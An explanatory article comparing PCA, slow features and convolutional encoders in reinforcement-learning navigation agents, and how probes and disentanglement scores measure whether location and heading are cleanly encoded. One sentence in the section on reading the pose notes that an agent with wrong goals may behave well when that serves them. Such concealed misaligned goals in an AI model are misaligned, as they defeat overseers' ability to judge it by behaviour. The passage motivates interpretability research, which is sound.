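# Comparing PCA, slow features and convolutional networks for interpretable reinforcement-learning agents

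## What does a feature extractor do in a reinforcement-learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. If the agent sees through a camera, each image consists of thousands of pixel values. A feature extractor, also called an encoder, turns each image into a much shorter list of numbers, called features, which the agent uses to choose its action. Principal component analysis (PCA) and slow feature analysis (SFA) are statistical methods that need only a collection of images to produce a feature extractor, while the convolutional neural network in a standard agent learns its features from the reward, together with the rest of the agent. The features these methods produce differ in how easily a person can use them to tell where the agent stands and which way it faces.

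### The agent and its loop

In each cycle, the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward and a new observation, here a camera image. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines the reward as a single number that indicates how well the agent is performing, and the policy as the mapping from states to actions that determines the agent's behaviour. Training repeats this cycle many thousands of times and adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

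An agent may remember earlier observations, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the choice of action as a = π(z), where π is the policy and z is an internal state that the agent updates after every observation. Without memory, the internal state is just the features of the current image, z = φ(o), where o is the image and φ is the feature extractor. The whole agent is then a = π(φ(o)).

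*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes Miniworld, a library of simple three-dimensional environments. In one of its tasks, as the Farama Foundation documents it, a red box stands at a random place in one big room. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it receives a colour image of the view in front of it. It earns 1 − 0.2 × (steps taken / steps allowed) if it reaches the box and nothing otherwise. With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that reaches the box after 50 steps earns 0.96, and one that reaches it on the last step earns 0.80. The reward does not depend on whether the agent can tell where it is.

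*Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks* (Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison of the three kinds of extractor. It uses the same actions and the same form of reward, in Miniworld layouts with several rooms or arms. Each turn rotates the agent 15 degrees, and each step forward moves it a small fixed distance.

Their images have 60 rows and 80 columns of pixels with three colour values each, or 60 × 80 × 3 = 14,400 numbers. The agent's pose (its location and heading) has only three: x, y and an angle. In the one-room task, the pose and the position of the box determine the whole image, so the 14,400 numbers vary in only a few independent ways. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, gave a simulated rat a wider field of view of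 320 degrees, so their images contain 38,400 numbers for the same three pose variables.

The feature extractor's output is between these two sizes. Lange and colleagues kept 32 features each for PCA and their version of SFA, a 450-fold reduction. The standard convolutional network, NatureCNN, outputs 512 features, a reduction of about 28-fold.

In software, the extractor is a separate part that a researcher can replace. Stable-Baselines3, the library that Lange and colleagues used, divides an agent's network into a features extractor and a second network that maps the features to an action and to a value, an estimate of the reward still to come (*Policy Networks*). They trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used general method with no special provision for navigation. The part after the extractor differed slightly between agents. PCA and SFA features passed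 through two further layers of 64 units before the agent chose an action, while the library attaches only a linear layer to NatureCNN under PPO. NatureCNN's 512 features must therefore make the right action, but not necessarily the pose, easy to compute with a weighted sum.

### Why a person would want to read the pose

If the agent walks past the red box, its features may have lost the box, or they may contain it and the policy may respond badly. You can't tell which from the agent's path alone, but you could if you were able to read the features directly. Lange and colleagues met this problem with an agent that used slow features in a layout of four coloured rooms. The agent did not react when the target came into view. They suspect the features were at fault, and they had trained the extractor in rooms without the target.

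The same difficulty arises far beyond small simulated rooms. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for looking inside an agent as well as at its behaviour. An agent that has a goal may fail repeatedly because it lacks the ability to reach it, and an agent with the wrong goals may still behave well when good behaviour serves them.

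Reducing the number of features can make an agent easier to interpret. *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018), a survey of methods that learn compact descriptions of an agent's situation, lists this as a benefit of low dimension, along with faster policy learning. However, 32 numbers can be as hard to interpret as 14,400 if nobody knows what any of them stands for.

Navigation suits the study of this question because researchers can check the answer. Miniworld computes each image from a position on the ground plane and a direction angle (Farama Foundation, *Design and Customization*), so a researcher can store the exact pose with every image. The library also draws a top-down view that the agent never receives. Answers are harder to check in other fields. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) points out that attempts to read properties of sentences from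 language models depend on datasets that people have already annotated, and on properties that they thought of in advance. A simulator removes the need for annotated datasets, but researchers must still think of the properties to check. A researcher who checks only for pose may overlook a feature that tracks the distance to the box.

A fair test also needs images that determine the pose. In a bare square room with four identical walls, the agent sees the same image from four different poses, one for each quarter turn of the room, so no function of a single image can tell them apart. Lange and colleagues removed this ambiguity from their four-room layout by giving every wall its own colour. Where such symmetries remain, a wrong pose estimate may result from ambiguous images rather than a flaw in the extractor.

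### What each extractor learns to do

PCA finds weighted sums of pixel values that vary as much as possible across a collection of images, each uncorrelated with the others, and keeps the few with the largest variance. It uses no information about what causes the variation or the order in which the agent received the images, so shuffling the images gives the same features.

SFA uses the time order of the images to find functions whose output changes as little as possible from one time step to the next, excluding the trivial solution of a constant output. In the one-room example, a turn of 15 degrees shifts the whole picture, so individual pixels change abruptly while the agent's x and y stay the same. *Vision-Based Robot Navigation through Combining Unsupervised Learning and Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* states the resulting expectation that slow features compactly encode the position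 and orientation of a robot exploring its surroundings. SFA needs the time order only during training. Afterwards, it can compute every feature from a single image, so slow features are not averages over past images, a common misunderstanding that Franzius and colleagues warn against. Lange and colleagues used hierarchical SFA (hSFA), which applies the method in layers, first to patches of the image and finally to the whole.

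NatureCNN is the library's default feature extractor for images. PPO adjusts its weights together with those of the policy, and a change in the features persists if it leads to actions that bring more reward. The training objective has no term that favors features that are slow, have a large variance or match the pose. In the one-room task, an agent can do well by turning until red appears in the middle of the image and then walking forward. This strategy doesn't depend on knowing the agent's location, so the network can discard that information without losing reward.

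*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) provides some evidence that this happens in practice. It examined PPO agents with memory in a foraging task, which were trained with an additional objective of predicting their own position. Without that objective, the accuracy of decoding position from the agents' internal state fell to chance. The task and network differ from those of Lange and colleagues, so the result may not apply to NatureCNN, but it is a reason not to assume that position can be decoded from every agent that navigates successfully.

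PCA and SFA are unsupervised because they use neither reward nor labels. In the standard agent, reward shapes NatureCNN's features during training, so it is not unsupervised. None of the three receives the true pose during training.

The extractors are also trained at different times. Lange and colleagues let an agent move at random through empty environments, collected 80,000 images, and trained both PCA and hSFA on them. They then fixed both extractors and used PPO to train a policy on the extracted features for one or two million steps. *Decoupling feature extraction from policy learning* (2019) describes the practical advantage of training the extractor first, which is that the agent doesn't have to learn its policy from raw pixels. NatureCNN's features, by contrast, keep changing until the policy's training ends. If they prove harder to interpret than slow features, the convolutional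 architecture, the reward, and the different training images may all contribute, so comparing the two extractors doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Four claims about encoding

A statement such as "the features encode the agent's location" can mean four different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

It may mean only that the information is present, so that some function, however complicated, could recover the pose from the features. Belinkov describes this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the property. Since the extractor computes its features from the image alone, they can never contain more information about the pose than the image does. The raw pixels therefore score at least as well as any features by this standard, even though 14,400 pixel values are not a readable account of where the agent is. A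 network can also meet this standard without training. Belinkov reports studies in which networks with random weights still produced features with a good deal of recoverable information.

A stronger claim is that a simple probe can predict the pose from the features. A probe is a model that a researcher fits afterwards to predict a known quantity from the features, and "simple" usually means linear, so that the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. The restriction matters because a powerful probe can work out the pose itself when the extractor has not, or can memorise its training examples. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who replaced the true labels with random ones. Nonlinear probes tended to score nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, while linear probes showed a clearer difference. But a linear probe can miss information that the features encode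 nonlinearly. Arghal and colleagues found, for example, that a language model moving through a small grid encodes a coarse map of it in this way.

A linear probe can recover the pose perfectly even if no single feature encodes it. Suppose an extractor has two features, x + y and x − y. For an agent at x = 3 and y = 5, they are 8 and −2. A linear probe recovers x exactly as half their sum and y as half their difference, although neither feature alone gives a coordinate. Similarly, an invertible linear mixture of 32 features can spread location and heading across all of them without changing what a linear probe can recover. A person who inspects the features one at a time would then find nothing recognisable. A good probe score and a clear picture of a single feature are therefore separate evidence.

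Finally, someone may mean that the policy uses the pose. If the box-seeking agent described above had an extractor with perfect x, y and heading among its features, all the other claims would hold, but the agent would still turn until it faced red and then walk forward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the general point that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between available information and causal use as well established. Conversely, a policy with nonlinear layers may use pose information that a linear probe cannot find.

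*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, a network that predicts how its features will change after an action and uses these predictions to plan. The task was to steer a point through two rooms joined by a door. A linear probe recovered position almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9977 where 1 would be exact, and position stayed readable even in training runs whose predictions never became accurate. In three runs, planning did worse than random movement although a position probe scored 0.99. The cause was a small debugging version of the environment, whose images looked right but were far from the training images. This is one author's work with a single random seed, and the planner is not a PPO policy, but one counterexample is enough to show that readable position does not guarantee competent behaviour.

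To find out whether a policy uses a quantity, a researcher has to intervene. For instance, they could change the heading in the features, leave everything else alone, and record whether the agent turns differently. Experiments of this kind on language models have had mixed results. In one that Belinkov describes, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to correct a model's internal representation of whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model then did better on sentences that tested agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties that probes could read very well, and found that the model's own performance did not necessarily fall much.

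*DeRep* (2026), a study of depth features for robot navigation, tests its features with a linear probe and, separately, by success at the task. The probe predicts an expert's next 16 positions from the fixed features, the robot's velocity and the direction of the goal. In the second test, separate policies, one of them trained with PPO, have to reach the goal without collisions. A high success rate in that test suggests that the representation as a whole is useful for the task, but it does not show which features the policy relied on.

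## How can one measure whether location and heading are cleanly and compactly encoded?

An encoding is clean if a feature varies with one quantity, such as location, and little with the others. It is compact if the quantity can be recovered from few features. Every measurement described here needs a set of images the extractor did not train on, the true pose for each image, and the features the extractor computes from it. Lange and colleagues used 80,000 such images per environment. Maps give a first impression of the encoding, probes measure how well a simple model recovers the pose from the features, and other scores measure cleanness and compactness separately.

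### Location maps

A location map is a top view of the environment in which the colour of each visited point shows the value of one feature. Lange and colleagues used deep red for large positive values, white for zero and deep blue for large negative values. If a feature follows x, the colour changes smoothly from one wall to the opposite wall. If it differs between rooms, each room has a patch of colour. A feature that depends on heading produces a tangle of coloured lines, because the agent crosses the same spot facing different ways and often takes several steps in one direction.

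In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) studied a transformer that navigates small grids. They plotted the same kind of data the other way round, reducing the transformer's 512 internal numbers to two principal components, using these as the axes, and colouring each point by the agent's place in the grid. Such a plot can show whether neighbouring places have similar representations, but it omits the other components.

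Both kinds of plot rely on a person's judgement. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, noted that visual inspection was still the standard way to evaluate such features, and proposed numerical scores to replace it. A location map also shows only one feature at a time, so it can miss a pose spread over many features, and it can't reliably distinguish a feature that depends on heading from one that is simply noisy.

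### Maps split by heading

Lange and colleagues separated these two cases by dividing the full circle into six 60-degree sectors and drawing one map for each. If a feature encodes only heading, each map is nearly one colour, and that colour changes from sector to sector. If it encodes only location, all six maps look alike. A noisy feature gives speckled maps in every sector.

Franzius and colleagues added orientation tuning curves, which plot a feature's value against heading, either at one position or averaged over all positions. In the averaged version, a band of one standard deviation around the curve shows how much the value changes with location.

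Split maps can still mislead if they are split by the wrong quantity. In one simulation by Franzius and colleagues, the virtual rat kept its eyes on a slowly moving point on the wall while it walked. Maps split by heading showed diagonal stripes in several features, as if those features mixed location and heading. Maps split by the point the rat was looking at showed that the same features cleanly encoded that point and were almost independent of location.

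### Linear probes for x and y

For the x coordinate, a linear probe on the features z₁ to zₙ has the form x̂ = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b. A researcher chooses the weights on one part of the data and computes the score on the rest:

R² = 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the mean of x. A score of 1 means exact prediction, 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative score means it does worse. A second probe does the same for y.

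The held-out data should come from a different stretch of time than the training data. Consecutive images from a walking agent are nearly identical, so a random split puts close copies of the training images into the test set. Lange and colleagues fitted their heading probes on the first 40,000 steps of their test data and evaluated them on the remaining 40,000, but they judged location only from maps.

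R² depends on the size of the room as well as on the error. In a room 10 units wide that the agent visits evenly, an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.29 units. The same error across a corridor 2 units wide gives an R² of 0.75. It is therefore useful to report the error in units of distance too.

### Probes for heading

Heading needs different treatment because it is circular. Headings of 359° and 1° differ by only 2°, and the agent sees almost the same image at both, but a regression on the raw angle treats them as 358° apart. It would have to predict very different values from nearly identical features. Averaging the two angles gives 180°, the opposite direction.

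This error remains even with ideal features. Suppose the features are sin φ and cos φ, where φ now stands for the heading, and all headings are equally common. The best linear prediction of the raw angle is then π − 2 sin φ, in radians. It gives 178° for a true heading of 1° and 182° for a true heading of 359°. Its R² is 0.61, although the two features determine the heading exactly.

The solution is to fit one linear probe to the sine of the heading and another to its cosine, and to combine their predictions ŝ and ĉ with the two-argument arctangent:

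φ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ)

Unlike the ordinary arctangent of ŝ/ĉ, the two-argument version uses the signs of ŝ and ĉ, so it can distinguish 45° from 225° even though the ratio is 1 in both cases. With d = |φ̂ − φ|, the circular error is the smaller of d and 360° − d, so it never exceeds 180°. Guessing at random gives an average error of 90°.

Lange and colleagues used this method and plotted the recovered heading against the true one. Such a plot is useful alongside the average error, because an average of 10° can mean that every estimate is off by 10°, or that one in eighteen is off by 180° and the rest are perfect. Points in the top-left and bottom-right corners of the plot are harmless, since they are small errors across the border between 0° and 360°.

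The arctangent returns an angle even when the predicted sine and cosine are both close to zero, which happens when the probe has found hardly any information about heading. Low R² values for sine and cosine indicate this problem.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A small neural network may predict the pose better than a linear probe. How much this gap matters to a human reader depends on the form of the encoding. For example, Franzius and colleagues found a slow feature that rises across the room like half a cosine wave. A linear probe on an ideal feature of this shape predicts the coordinate with an R² of 0.986, and a nonlinear probe can predict it exactly. This gap is harmless because a person can easily read the coordinate from the feature's map. A large gap is more serious because a reader needs a second model to decode the features, and that model may itself do some of the computation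 needed to find the pose.

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that received its grid as text. They trained probes to identify the content of each cell (agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding outside the grid) from the model's internal activations just before it began to reason about its next move. In 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of cells and a small neural network for 75.7%. They base their conclusion that the map is nonlinear on this gap.

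However, the design of the probe explains at least part of this gap. The probe received the activations together with the x and y of the cell in question, and a linear probe can only add the contributions of the two. A different grid changes the activations, but this shifts a class's score by the same amount at every cell. The probe therefore ranks cells by how likely they are to hold the agent rather than open floor in the same order in every grid. It would fail even if the activations contained the agent's coordinates as two plain numbers.

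A fairer linear test predicts a quantity directly from the activations. When that quantity was the distance to the goal, the gap between the linear probe and the network disappeared. Before reasoning, R² was 0.42 for the probe and 0.40 for the network. This weakens the case that the map is not linear, but doesn't prove that it is, since distance is a different quantity.

The 75.7% also does not reflect how coarse the recovered map is. The network often marked several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal, although its best single guess averaged less than two steps from the true cell.

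Instead of comparing two probes, one can plot the prediction error, or loss, for a whole series of probes of increasing size. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, summarise this curve in a score called explicitness:

E = 1 − A / T

A is the area between the curve and its lowest point. T is what that area would be if the loss fell in a straight line from the loss of a trivial guess to the best possible value. E is 1 if the smallest probe already achieves the lowest loss.

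Explicitness needs a measure of accuracy beside it, because a constant feature also has an explicitness of 1. Larger probes cannot improve on the smallest one for such a feature. The score also depends on the kind of probe. For linear mixtures of the true factors behind images of a robot arm, Eastwood and colleagues found an explicitness of 1.0 with neural networks, the smallest of which was linear, but 0.72 with random forests, which combine many decision trees and split on one feature at a time.

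### Positional and directional variance

Probes use all features together, so a perfect score does not show whether any single feature is clean. Franzius and colleagues measure this with two variances. If f(r, φ) is the value of a feature at position r and heading φ, then

η_r = ⟨var_r f(r, φ)⟩_φ

η_φ = ⟨var_φ f(r, φ)⟩_r

The positional variance η_r is how much a feature varies across all positions at a fixed heading, averaged over headings. The directional variance η_φ is the feature's variance across headings at a fixed position, averaged over positions.

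Each feature can be plotted as a point, with η_φ on the horizontal axis and η_r on the vertical axis. An ideal location feature lies at the top left because it varies with position but not with heading, and an ideal heading feature lies at the bottom right.

Multiplying a feature by 10 multiplies both variances by 100, so features need a common scale before comparison. Slow features have unit variance by definition, but a researcher must rescale ordinary PCA and NatureCNN features to match. After rescaling, the ideal location feature has η_φ = 0 and η_r = 1, and the ideal heading feature has η_φ = 1 and η_r = 0.

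If the agent faces all directions equally often at every position, features that mix location and heading lie away from the two ideal points. The sum of a location part and a heading part lies on the straight line between those points, at (0.5, 0.5) if the parts are equally strong. The product of the two parts can lie at (1, 1). For example, in a room of width L, the feature 2 cos(πx/L) cos φ varies with position at most headings and with heading at most positions.

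The threshold for a clean encoding is a matter of choice. Franzius and colleagues described features with an η_φ of at most 0.1 in a narrow track as mostly independent of heading.

A feature can have a high η_r even if one cannot read the location from it. A feature that alternates between two values in a fine checkerboard across the floor has the same η_r as one that rises steadily from wall to wall. The numbers also do not measure how features encode quantities other than position and heading, such as the point on the wall in the earlier example.

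### Compactness curves

To measure compactness, one can fit the probe to a single feature, then to two, and so on, and plot the held-out score against the number of features. The earlier the curve levels off at a high score, the more compact the encoding.

The result depends on the order in which one adds the features. PCA orders them by variance and SFA by slowness, so one can take the first k. This tests whether the pose comes early in the extractor's own order. Lange and colleagues report that heading tends to appear in later slow features, so a heading curve in this order would start low even if a few later features encode heading well. Alternatively, one can add whichever feature improves the score most at each step. This tests whether a few features suffice, regardless of their order, but it requires choosing the features on data separate from the final test data.

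NatureCNN's 512 features have no natural order, so Lange and colleagues applied PCA to them and fitted the heading probe to the first 32 components. The comparison is fairer because all extractors supply the same number of inputs, but this step may discard heading information in components with small variance.

Matching the number of features matters because more features tend to give better scores. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, on robot-arm images with seven underlying factors. They scored informativeness, which is 1 minus the prediction error, alongside explicitness:

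| Number of features | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

They therefore also report size, measured as the number of factors divided by the number of features. For the three pose variables, this ratio is about 0.09 with 32 features and 0.006 with 512.

### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

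Eastwood and Williams measure cleanness and compactness from a single table of importances, R. A probe predicts each factor, such as x or y, from the features, and R_ij is the importance of feature i for predicting factor j. In a linear probe, this is the absolute weight of the feature, after scaling all features and factors to unit variance. In a random forest, it is the share of splits that use the feature.

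Disentanglement tells whether a feature serves only one factor. For feature i, one divides its importances by their sum to obtain shares P_ij, and computes

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

where K is the number of factors. The score is 1 if the feature matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important features, so unused features hardly affect it.

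Completeness tells whether a factor needs only one feature. The formula is the same, but the shares Q_ij now describe how the importance for factor j is distributed over the L features:

C_j = 1 + Σ_i Q_ij log_L Q_ij

Informativeness is how well the probe predicts the factors. Eastwood and Williams report it as an error, so lower is better, while the later paper reverses the scale. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies the same scores to current interpretability methods.

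Heading is difficult to score here too. Eastwood and Williams point out that a single ordinary variable cannot accurately capture a circular factor, and they found several features that resembled the sine and cosine of one. If heading is split equally between 2 of 32 features, its completeness is 0.8, even though a continuous encoding needs at least two features. Treating sine and cosine as separate factors avoids lowering the score for this reason.

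Another difficulty is the choice of axes for location. Eastwood and Williams warn that if the data only allow a method to find the factors up to a rotation, disentanglement and completeness are not valid measures, but informativeness is. In an open room, the x and y axes are arbitrary, and an extractor might just as well encode the two diagonals. This lowers its disentanglement score, but η_r and η_φ still have the values expected for a clean location feature.

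The scores also vary considerably with the type of probe. In tests by Eastwood and colleagues, the same raw pixels from the robot-arm images had a disentanglement score of 0.22 with a neural network and 0.84 with a random forest. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same type of probe and the same measure of importance.

### An example with equal probe scores

Suppose an agent visits a square room evenly and faces all directions equally often everywhere. Let X and Y be its coordinates, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let s = √2 sin φ and c = √2 cos φ, which have the same mean and variance. One extractor outputs X, Y, s and c as its four features. Another outputs

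- (X + Y + s + c) / 2
- (X − Y + s − c) / 2
- (X + Y − s − c) / 2
- (X − Y − s + c) / 2

A linear probe recovers everything from either set. In the second, for instance, X is half the sum of the four features. The other measurements differ:

| Measurement | Separate features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| R² for x and y, all features | 1 | 1 |
| Circular error for heading | 0° | 0° |
| η_φ and η_r | 0 and 1 for X and Y; 1 and 0 for s and c | 0.5 and 0.5 for all four |
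| R² for x from the best single feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Features needed to recover location exactly with a linear probe | 2 | 4 |
| Disentanglement and completeness | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

A person could read the first set from its maps, while every map of the second would show a mixture of location and heading.

Each feature in the first set recovers one of X, Y, s and c completely, while each feature in the second explains a quarter of the variance in each of the four. The average R² rises by 0.25 with each added feature in both sets, so the compactness curve shows the difference only if one draws it separately for location and heading.

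Rotating only the location axes, so that the features are (X + Y)/√2, (X − Y)/√2, s and c, lowers both disentanglement and completeness to 0.75. Two features still suffice for location, and the positional and directional variances remain ideal.

Eastwood and colleagues tested a similar contrast with the seven factors of the robot-arm images. In theory, a uniform linear mixture of the true factors scores 0 on both disentanglement and completeness. They measured 0.13 for disentanglement and 0.22 for completeness with neural-network probes, so even a thoroughly mixed representation may score somewhat above 0 in practice.

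### Baselines

A probe score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Three baselines help show how much of the score is due to the extractor's training.

One useful baseline is the same probe fitted to the raw pixels. If it predicts heading just as well, the feature extractor has not made heading easier to decode, although it may have made the encoding more compact. With enough data, a linear probe on the pixels will do at least as well as one on PCA features, because a weighted sum of PCA features is itself a weighted sum of pixels. Lange and colleagues recovered heading about as well from PCA as from slow features, so a linear probe on the pixels should also be able to recover it. With 14,400 inputs, however, such a probe can easily overfit, so it needs regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

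The second baseline is an untrained encoder, a copy of the network with random weights. It has the same architecture and number of features, so any advantage of the trained network over it comes from training. This baseline is particularly important for NatureCNN because probes have recovered a lot of information from random networks. Testing several random copies shows how much the score varies by chance. For PCA, the equivalent baseline is a set of 32 random weighted sums of pixels.

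The third is to assign the poses to the wrong images and repeat the whole procedure. R² on held-out data should then be about 0 or below, and the circular error should be about 90° if headings are evenly distributed. A clearly better result points to a fault in the evaluation, such as test images that also occur in the training data. Consecutive poses are similar, so shuffling them individually makes the labels far more erratic than real ones. Shifting the whole sequence of poses by a long interval keeps it smooth while breaking its link to the images.

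## What does principal component analysis keep of an agent's view?

An agent's heading is easier to find in PCA features than its location, because turning changes the image more regularly than walking does, and regular changes suit PCA's weighted sums of pixels.

### The algorithm

If one writes each image as a vector o of pixel values, PCA has four steps:

1. Average each pixel over all n training images and subtract the resulting mean image, ō, from every image.
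2. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σᵢ (oᵢ − ō)(oᵢ − ō)ᵀ. Its entry for two pixels is positive if both tend to be brighter than average in the same images.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the vectors v of length 1 with Cv = λv, and keep the few with the largest λ.
4. For any image, compute the features zⱼ = vⱼᵀ(o − ō).

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the feature that its eigenvector v produces. They also point out that the sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary, so repeating the analysis with different software may swap red and blue on a location map.

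One can rebuild an approximate image from the features as ō + Σⱼ zⱼvⱼ. No other set of the same number of weighted sums allows a linear reconstruction with a smaller total squared error on the training images. PCA is optimal in this sense, which concerns only pixels. An error of a given size counts the same in a patch of sky as in a doorway the agent could use to work out where it is.

The order of the images does not affect the covariance matrix, because the matrix is a sum with one term per image, and no term compares an image with the next one.

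### Why turning produces sines and cosines

Suppose an agent with a 360° panoramic camera turns on the spot. Consider a single row of N pixels with brightness x₀ to x_{N−1}, measured from the row's mean. A turn by s columns puts x_{m+s} into column m, and whatever leaves the image at one end returns at the other. If all N headings are equally common, the covariance between columns a and b is

C_ab = (1/N) Σ_s x_{a+s} x_{b+s}

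Moving both columns one place to the right just reorders the terms of the sum, so their covariance depends only on the distance between them around the circle. Each row of C is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, which makes C a circulant matrix.

Multiplying a vector by a circulant matrix replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights at every position. If the vector is a sampled wave, the result is a wave of the same frequency. A covariance matrix is also symmetric, so it changes only the wave's height. The eigenvectors are therefore the Fourier modes cos(2πkm/N) and sin(2πkm/N) for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The panorama's content determines only the eigenvalues, and therefore the order of the modes.

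With the heading φ = 2πs/N, and apart from a constant factor, the two features for wave k are

Σ_m x_{m+s} cos(2πkm/N) = A_k cos(kφ + α_k)

Σ_m x_{m+s} sin(2πkm/N) = −A_k sin(kφ + α_k)

where A_k and α_k are the amplitude and phase of that wave in the panorama before the turn.

A panorama of four columns with brightness 10, 6, 2 and 6 is small enough to check by hand. The deviations from the mean are 4, 0, −4 and 0, and each quarter turn shifts them by one place. The first row of the covariance matrix C is 8, 0, −8, 0, and the leading eigenvectors are (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2. At headings φ of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the first feature is 5.7, 0, −5.7 and 0, which is 5.7 cos φ. The second is 0, −5.7, 0 and 5.7, which is −5.7 sin φ.

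Only the pair with k = 1 identifies the heading by itself. The pair with k = 2, for example, repeats every half turn. At the centre of a square room with four identical walls, the view repeats every quarter turn, so only waves with k = 4, 8 and so on remain, and the features also repeat every quarter turn.

Uenohara and Kanade (1998), in *Optimal Approximation of Uniformly Rotated Images*, derived the link between PCA and cosine waves for pictures of a single object rotated in the image plane. Microscopists use this link to analyse particle images in all rotations, as *Fourier-Bessel rotational invariant eigenimages* (2012) explains. Skočaj and Leonardis (2004), in *Appearance-Based Localization using CCA*, checked it for a robot's panorama from one position. The first two PCA features followed a sine and a cosine of the heading. A supervised method given the true sine and cosine as labels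 found the same two-dimensional space of features, so the labels added nothing here. However, a wave-shaped feature does not prove that PCA has found the heading, because PCA can also produce waves from other smooth data.

Jogan, Žagar and Leonardis (2003), in *Karhunen–Loéve Expansion of a Set of Rotated Templates*, proved that when the images come from several positions, each row of an eigenvector is still a wave, with an amplitude and phase that can differ between rows. Turning in place changes the phase of a feature pair but not its amplitude, while moving to another position can change both. If the scenery is distant, the phase for a given heading is nearly constant across a room, so the pair encodes heading fairly cleanly. Nearby landmarks appear in different directions from different places, so the phase depends on location as well as heading.

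### A narrow field of view

A forward-facing camera captures only part of the 360° around the agent. If its view is 60° wide, a 15° turn removes a quarter of the picture at one edge and adds new scenery at the other.

The covariance between two columns may still depend only on their distance, but the first and last columns are no longer neighbours. The covariance matrix is then constant along each diagonal but does not wrap around. Such a matrix is called Toeplitz, and its eigenvectors are only approximately waves. Unser (1984), in *On the Approximation of the Discrete Karhunen-Loeve Transform for Stationary Processes*, examined how well fast standard transforms approximate these eigenvectors. A flat image departs even from the Toeplitz pattern, because a small turn moves points at the left and right edges farther than points in the centre, by about a third in a 60° view.

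The features themselves change more. The weights now cover only a segment of the circle, so they no longer isolate one multiple of the heading. Each feature is instead a sum of waves with many values of k. For instance, a feature that measures the average brightness of the view rises whenever the agent faces a window, so in a room with two windows it peaks at two headings.

A probe must then combine several features to obtain sin φ and cos φ. Lange and colleagues' heading probe succeeded on PCA features, so this can work with a front view, although the panorama derivation does not guarantee it.

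### Why location is harder

When the agent steps forward, nearby surfaces grow and move more in the image than distant ones, and walls hide or reveal what lies behind them, so the whole image does not shift by one fixed amount.

Suppose a red box always stands in the same place. Its area in the image falls with the square of its distance from the agent. If it covers 1,600 pixels at a distance of 1, it covers 400 at 2, 100 at 4 and 64 at 5. A weighted sum that counts red pixels therefore drops by 1,200 between distances 1 and 2, but by only 36 between 4 and 5. It also drops to zero at any distance if the agent turns away or a wall hides the box.

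Turning also makes it harder for a linear probe to predict location. In the panorama case, every feature with k ≥ 1 averages to zero over all headings at each position. If the agent faces all directions equally often everywhere, these features have no correlation with x or y, so the probe can use only the k = 0 features, which measure the average brightness of each row around the full circle. The amplitudes A_k also carry location information, but calculating them requires squaring the two features of a pair and adding the results, which a linear probe can't do. A narrow image doesn't contain the full circle, so a weighted sum can't simply average out the heading.

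PCA is also limited by which weighted sums it chooses. Vlassis, Motomura and Kröse (2000), in *Supervised Linear Feature Extraction for Mobile Robot Localization*, compared it with a method that used known positions to choose the weights. On 300 panoramas from an office, they scored how uncertain the robot's position remained once the features were known. With a single feature, the score was 0.78 for PCA and 0.29 for the supervised method, where lower is better. Both features were linear, so PCA missed a weighted sum that was better for locating the robot. The gap closed as they added up to ten features, which suggests that PCA had spread the location information over later components.

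### Finding a robot's position in an eigenspace

Roboticists have nevertheless used PCA to locate robots with good accuracy. They call the space of the leading eigenvectors an eigenspace. Jogan and Leonardis (2003), in *Robust localization using an omnidirectional appearance-based subspace model of environment*, took panoramic images at 62 positions on a 60 cm grid in a room of roughly 6 by 9 metres. They computed the PCA features of these images and interpolated between the positions to obtain a continuous surface. They then located the robot by projecting a new image into the eigenspace and searching for the nearest point on that surface.

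With all images facing the same way and ten features, the average error on 100 test images was 12 cm. For arbitrary headings, each training image was shifted into 50 orientations, 7.2° apart, and the test images were rotated at random. The error was 16 cm with ten complex eigenvectors, which correspond to about 20 ordinary features. A small number of features therefore contained location information, but recovering it required a stored map and a search.

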